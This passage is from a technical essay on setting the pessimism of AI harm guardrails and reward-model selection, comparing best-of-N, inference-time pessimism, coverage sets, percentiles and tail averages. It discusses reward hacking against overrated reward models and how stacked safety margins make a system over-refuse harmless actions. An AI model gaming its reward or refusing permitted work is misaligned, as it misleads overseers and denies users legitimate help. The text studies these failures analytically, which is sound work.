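InferenceTimePessimism makes a bad response about 30 times more likely than usual, but a larger sample doesn't raise that figure. It would work equally well if every reward model made the same mistake, because it relies on bad responses being rare, not on reward models disagreeing. Best-of-N does almost as well here with a suitable N, but the best N is hard to know in advance.

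The experimental results are consistent with this. With 8,192 responses per problem and a weak reward model, best-of-N reduced one language model's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences Huang and colleagues measured were not statistically significant, and they had tuned β for the comparison.

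Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it limits all unusual responses alike. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal activity. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 responses.

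| Test | Reward model alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar response. Part of the gain may come from recognising properly formatted answers, since the wrong answer Yu and colleagues use as an example also broke the formatting instructions. They expect the method to work for safety too, but these tests measured only whether a language model with 3 billion parameters answered correctly.

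Other methods make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) did this through extra training. A language model optimised against that reward model did better without a relative-entropy penalty than with one, and moved far from its original behaviour without reward hacking. So penalising every unusual response can prevent real improvements.

Penalising rarity also does little about common errors. In the example above, suppose the overrated bad responses made up 8% of the total, about the share of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data. With the same β, InferenceTimePessimism would return a bad response every time. It could also return common but harmful medical advice if the reward model overrated it.

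## How much pessimism, and how to set it

Every rule in the preceding sections has a setting that controls its pessimism, such as the weight on the worst model, the curvature of φ or the size of a penalty for disagreement. Setting it to zero is a serious option, because an ambiguity-neutral system already avoids actions that are likely enough to do serious harm.

### Counting the same danger twice

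If the harm in the three-model example is worse than a loss of 100, the designer can raise the loss. If the designer then also adds pessimism about models because the harm is so bad, they count its severity twice.

Separate safety margins also multiply. Suppose the people who estimate probabilities double them to be safe, those who estimate the loss double it, and those who write the decision rule require the benefit to be at least twice the expected loss. Each margin looks modest, but together they make the system refuse any action whose original estimated probability of harm is above 1.25%, an eighth of the 10% break-even point.

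Model weights can also contain hidden caution. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that a more pessimistic prior can replace both the exponential smooth rule and a rule that averages over the worst share of the models. In their example, a statistician must decide whether a trial succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3. The penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for each further trial. The statistician gives 1/3 a weight of 0.1, but a mild aversion to ambiguity leads them to plan as if the weight were 0.232. The best answer is 2/3 with either weight, so the extra caution makes no difference here. It could change a closer decision, particularly if 0.1 was already a cautious figure.

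A common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the models' estimates to the average estimate of harm. In the three-model example, the average is 5.1% and the standard deviation is 8.5 percentage points, so the system refuses when the penalty exceeds about 0.58 standard deviations, which brings the estimate to 10%. Suppose a nervous designer gave the 30% model its weight of 0.1 in that example, when the evidence supports only 0.05. At 0.05, the system would refuse only if the penalty exceeded 1.0 standard deviations. If the designer inflates the weight and also sets the penalty at 0.7 standard deviations, the system refuses, though neither step alone would have caused a refusal.

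An AI system can avoid this by counting the severity of the harm in the loss and the strength of the evidence in the weights, and using pessimism only for what those two leave out.

### What could justify more

They leave out doubt about the weights themselves. Suppose the designer thinks that any weight could be too low by a factor of two. In the worst case, the three weights, starting with the optimistic model, are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Acting is still worth 0.8, so the system acts. If the weights could be too low by a factor of three, the worst case gives the 30% model a weight of 0.3 and the 5% model the other 0.7. Acting is then worth −2.5, so the system refuses. It starts refusing at a factor of about 2.2. Even a factor of two may be too large if the weights come from thousands of comparable cases, while a factor of three may be too small if somebody made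 them up.

Another possible reason for pessimism, the *optimizer's curse*, is weaker than it looks. The curse is a system's tendency to pick actions whose value it overestimates. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a system has no such tendency on average if it scores each policy by its average return over the correctly weighted models. That average already accounts for all the data used to choose the policy, so it is as accurate for the chosen policy as for any other.

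They illustrated this with a task that had five states, three actions and 100 observations. A planner that used the observed frequencies as the true probabilities consistently got a lower return than it predicted. Merging the models into one average model before planning narrowed the gap slightly, and averaging each policy's return over the separate models closed it. Overestimation therefore justifies a penalty only when the estimates are not proper averages, as with most neural networks, or when the prior is wrong.

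The third reason for pessimism is that an operator may have to promise a minimum result. A hospital, for example, might let a system choose treatments only if the operator can state a result that the system will almost certainly achieve. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) call an estimate of a policy's return *safe* if the true return is at least that high with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the safe estimate is poor, the people responsible can collect more data or keep their current policy. An average estimate can't support that promise, because the true return may well be lower. The promise determines how pessimistic the estimate must be, although someone still has to choose the probability.

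### Sets that cover the truth

The usual way to meet such a guarantee is to build a set of plausible models that contains the true model with the chosen probability, then plan for the worst model in the set. The cut-off in the harm guardrail has the same purpose. In the three-model example, a set with 95% coverage must include all three models, so the system refuses.

Coverage is enough for a safe estimate, but it is more than the decision requires. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one action and three possible results. The first two are worth 0.25 each and the third is worth −1. The evidence is equivalent to having seen these results 10, 10 and 1 times, so their average probabilities are about 48%, 48% and 4%. An 80% coverage set contains every distribution whose three probabilities differ from these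 averages by at most 27.7 percentage points in total. The worst distribution in the set gives the third result a probability of 18%, which lowers the action's expected value to only 0.025.

Most of that 0.277 comes from uncertainty about how the good outcomes split between the first two results. The split doesn't matter, because both are worth the same, but the worst-case calculation can use the whole allowance on the bad result. If the system directly calculates the value that the action exceeds with 80% probability, it gets about 0.15 (Lobo, Zick and colleagues report 0.17).

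The problem grows with the number of possible next states. Their theorem shows that, with plenty of data and at 95% confidence, a coverage set is wider in some direction than the smaller set that protects one decision at a time. It is at least 1.5 times as wide with three possible next states, and about five times as wide with 50.

Petrik and Russell explain that a coverage set gives a valid lower bound for every policy, but the system needs one only for the policy it will use. Their alternative starts with a guess about how valuable each next state is and builds a small set that gives a safe estimate for that guess. It then plans against the set, which produces new values for the states. If the set doesn't give a safe estimate for the new values, the method enlarges it to cover them as well and plans again.

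The first test used a single transition to one of five states, with 200 simulated datasets of each size and a target of 95%. The coverage sets never gave an overestimate, while the tailored set did so 5% of the time, as intended, and its estimates were closer to the truth. In two larger planning tasks, even the tailored set never gave an overestimate, so it was more cautious than the target required.

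A bound with a 95% chance of holding for each action separately is adequate for a harm guardrail if the system picks its action from the same data that produced the bound. But if another agent proposes the actions, it may have information the guardrail lacks, and could settle on one of the few actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. A bound designed to hold for all actions at once is more useful in that case, even though it blocks more harmless actions.

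### Percentiles and tail averages

A designer can also work with the distribution of returns across the models instead of building a set. A system that follows the *percentile* rule, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied in 2010, maximises the return it will exceed with a chosen probability. A system that uses a *tail average*, also called conditional value at risk, maximises its average return over the worst models, up to a chosen share of the total weight. The table applies both rules to acting in the three-model example.

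| Worst share of belief | Percentile value | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −20 | −20 |
| 20% | 5 | −7.5 |
| 30% | 5 | −3.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.8 |

The percentile value jumps from −20 to 5 when the share reaches 10%, because the rule then ignores the 30% model. It would ignore that model even if the model predicted certain harm. In that case acting would be worth −2.1 on the weighted average, so a system with no pessimism would refuse, while a system using the 20% percentile would act. A rule that people adopt for its caution can therefore be less cautious than averaging where the harm is worst. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik criticise the percentile rule for ignoring the tail in this way, and also for ignoring average performance.

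The tail average has no such gap. The system refuses when it averages over less than about the worst 46% of belief. Averaging over the worst 46% is the same as letting an adversary multiply each weight by up to 1/0.46, or about 2.2, the factor from the argument about untrusted weights. A designer can therefore choose the share by asking how wrong the weights might be, which is easier to discuss than the curvature of φ.

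It also avoids a defect of the standard-deviation penalty, which counts unexpectedly good results against an action. Suppose one action is worth 1 under every model. Another is worth 1 under models with a combined weight of 0.9 and is worth 10 under the rest, so its average is 1.9 and its standard deviation is 2.7. With a penalty of 0.58 standard deviations, the second action scores about 0.3, below the first action's 1, although it is at least as good under every model.

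Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik recommend a *soft-robust* score that mixes the ordinary average with an average over the worst cases, called the tail. The designer chooses what share of cases the tail includes and how much weight it gets. They tested the score on a simulated farm with 51 levels of pest population, using 300 observations and 100 models. The policy that ignored uncertainty earned the most on average but had a substantial chance of losing more than $5,000. A coverage-based policy reduced that risk but earned less on average, while the soft-robust policies offered better combinations of risk and average profit.

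In a second test, on chemotherapy decisions for simulated patients, giving the tail more weight made policies more robust on the 100 models used for training. The pattern didn't fully hold on 50 new models. A finite sample contains few very bad models, so a policy can learn to perform well on those few without becoming safer in general.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues compared several methods by the return that each method's policy exceeded under 95% of the test models. Their own method applies a percentile at each step of planning.

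| Method | Stock control | Pest control |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile at each step | 458 | −4,577 |
| Soft-robust | 461 | −6,933 |
| Coverage set, with its shape also optimised | 454 | −5,408 |
| Coverage set | 370 | −6,013 |
| Coverage set without a prior | 0 | −9,127 |

The largest sets did worst even by this cautious measure. A planner that prepares for nearly impossible models gives up return under the bad models that are likely. But the test models came from the same distribution as the training models, so the comparison depends on the weights being right. If they were badly wrong, a larger set might have helped.

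Finding the best policy over many steps is NP-hard for both the percentile and the tail average. But when a system only has to decide whether to take a single action, it can calculate either one almost instantly from a list of weighted models.

### Using part of the range

Sometimes the available information is only a range, with no weights. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) starts from a set of probabilities that the decision maker knows to contain the true one. Its axioms lead to maxmin over a selected part of that set, and the decision maker's attitude determines how much is selected. Ordinary maxmin combines information and attitude in one set. The paper separates them by modelling how a person compares the same bet under different information. One person is more averse to imprecision than another exactly when the first person's selected set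 always contains the second's, whatever their attitudes to known risks.

Under further axioms, the selected set is the full set shrunk towards a central point, with each probability keeping a fraction ε of its original distance from that point. An agent with ε = 0 uses only the central point and maximises expected utility, while one with ε = 1 uses the whole set.

The central point depends only on the set's shape. For a range of harm probabilities from 1% to 30%, it is the midpoint, 15.5%, so the system refuses even with ε = 0. Using the midpoint is reasonable for someone who knows only the range, but it ignores the weights in the three-model example, which favour the lower end. A designer could instead use the weighted average, 5.1%, as the centre. The upper end of the selected range is then 5.1% plus ε times 24.9 points, and the system refuses when ε exceeds about 0.20. Setting ε to 0.20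 is equivalent to using Ellsberg's rule with a confidence of 0.80.

A designer could also use this set-up to measure ε in the people a system might harm. The designer could describe an action with a best estimate of 5.1% and a range from 1% to 30%, then ask them what known probability of harm would be equally acceptable. An answer of 8% corresponds to an ε of about 0.12, at which the system would act. Asking about several ranges would test the rule, because the answers should all give roughly the same ε. If they don't, no single setting represents what those people want.

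### Settings that agree on one case

Two designers might tune different rules until their systems make the same choice in a test case, but the systems can still choose differently in the next case. The table gives the setting at which each rule starts to make the system refuse, in the original example and two variations.

| Rule | Original example | 30% model's weight cut to 0.05 | Pessimistic model at 60% instead of 30% |
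|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation penalty | Above 0.58 | Above 1.00 | Above 0.11 |
| Tail average | Below the worst 46% | Below the worst 25% | Below the worst 79% |
| Percentile | Confidence above 90% | Confidence above 95% | Confidence above 90% |
| Range around the weighted average | ε above 0.20 | ε above 0.24 | ε above 0.04 |

A penalty of 0.5 and a percentile with 85% confidence both lead the system to act in the original example, but in the last column the penalty leads it to refuse while the percentile still lets it act. An ε of 0.25 leads it to refuse in every column, and a tail average over the worst 30% does the same except where the weight is 0.05. A designer should therefore check a setting on many cases with different patterns of disagreement, and expect to need a new setting after switching rules.

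### Tuning without outcomes

Developers of offline learners usually choose a penalty by trying several in the true environment, as in the penalty sweep on NEUBAY's tasks, although offline learning is supposed to avoid such trials. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that this testing is often extensive and undocumented. It affects scores and can also change which method ranks higher. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reanalysed published results and found that the ranking of two methods reversed once developers could try eight policies in the environment. Developers can't set a harm estimator's pessimism this way for severe harms, because each failed trial would cause one of the harms the estimator is meant to prevent.

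Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose settings using only the recorded data. They first tune an ensemble of models so that the squared error of its average prediction and the spread of its members' predictions are both small and about equal. If the error is much larger than the spread, the members make similar but wrong predictions. The researchers then use the ensemble to simulate each candidate policy and keep the settings with the highest median return.

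In 18 of 28 tuning tasks, the simulated returns had a strong and statistically significant correlation with the true returns. A method that tuned by experiment needed between 5,000 and 36,000 steps in the true environment to match the result on four tasks, and never matched it on a fifth. On a running task, a version designed to predict its own performance was off by 120 points on average, while an older evaluation method was off by 470. With little data, the self-predicting version tended to underestimate its performance, which is safer than overestimating it.

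A designer of harm estimators could use the comparison of error and spread to set the penalty. If the models' disagreement is only half their typical error, a penalty of 0.58 standard deviations is too small, and the designer should roughly double it. But the comparison covers only situations like those in the data. Fellows and colleagues accept that value estimates are biased when the data cover little of what a policy would do, and they collected varied datasets to test their value estimates. They expect the models in the ensemble to disagree more in unfamiliar situations. That disagreement would serve as a warning, but it won't appear if all the models make the same mistake.

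Their median is also the wrong measure for rare harm. In the three-model example, about 95% of simulated actions end without harm, so the median result of acting is the full benefit of 10, and it would stay there until the average probability of harm reached 50%. Tuning the penalty on the median would therefore favour any value small enough to let the system act. Fellows and colleagues mention lower percentiles as an alternative for more cautious users, but the user would then have to choose the percentile, which again means choosing how pessimistic to be.

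### Checking past estimates against what happened

Once a system has been in use for some time, its designer can compare its estimates with the results. The estimates are *calibrated* if, of the actions given a 5% chance of harm, about 5% caused harm. If 10% did, the designer has direct evidence that the system needs more caution, and a measure of how much more.

This works well for common, mild harms and badly for rare ones. The table shows how many similar, independent actions must all turn out harmless before the designer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harm is below a given level.

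| Rate of harm to rule out | Harmless actions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

A system that takes 1,000 actions a day would need more than eight years to reach the last row, and its users, tasks and software would change long before then. The designer also can't wait for harms to accumulate if one of them would be a disaster.

The record also leaves out the actions that the system blocked. Even among the actions it allowed, a well-calibrated system can make serious mistakes. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance of harm to each of 1,000 actions, but the true probability is 0.1% for 990 of them and 90% for the other ten. About ten harms will occur, as predicted, even though the system's estimates didn't distinguish the dangerous actions from the rest. Sorting the actions into finer groups could expose the error, but each group would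 contain fewer cases.

Checking a cautious bound is harder still. Petrik and Russell created the true model themselves, so they could count how often their safe estimates failed. Outside a simulation, nobody observes an action's true probability of harm. A single harm after an estimate of "at most 5%" might be bad luck, and a harmless result is weak evidence that the bound was right.

Designers can get more evidence from milder, more frequent events, such as a deleted file that somebody restored from a backup. This evidence helps if the same weaknesses cause both mild and severe harms. But a system might judge everyday deletions accurately and still misjudge a command that also destroys the backups.

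A designer can also plant dangerous actions in a sealed copy of the environment, where they can do no real harm. If the system blocks all of 299 such actions, drawn at random from some class of dangers, the designer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of that class. The designer could raise the penalty until the system passes this test, using new cases for the final check, and count how many harmless actions it blocks along the way. This would measure both the benefit and the drawback of a given amount of pessimism, but only for the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant.
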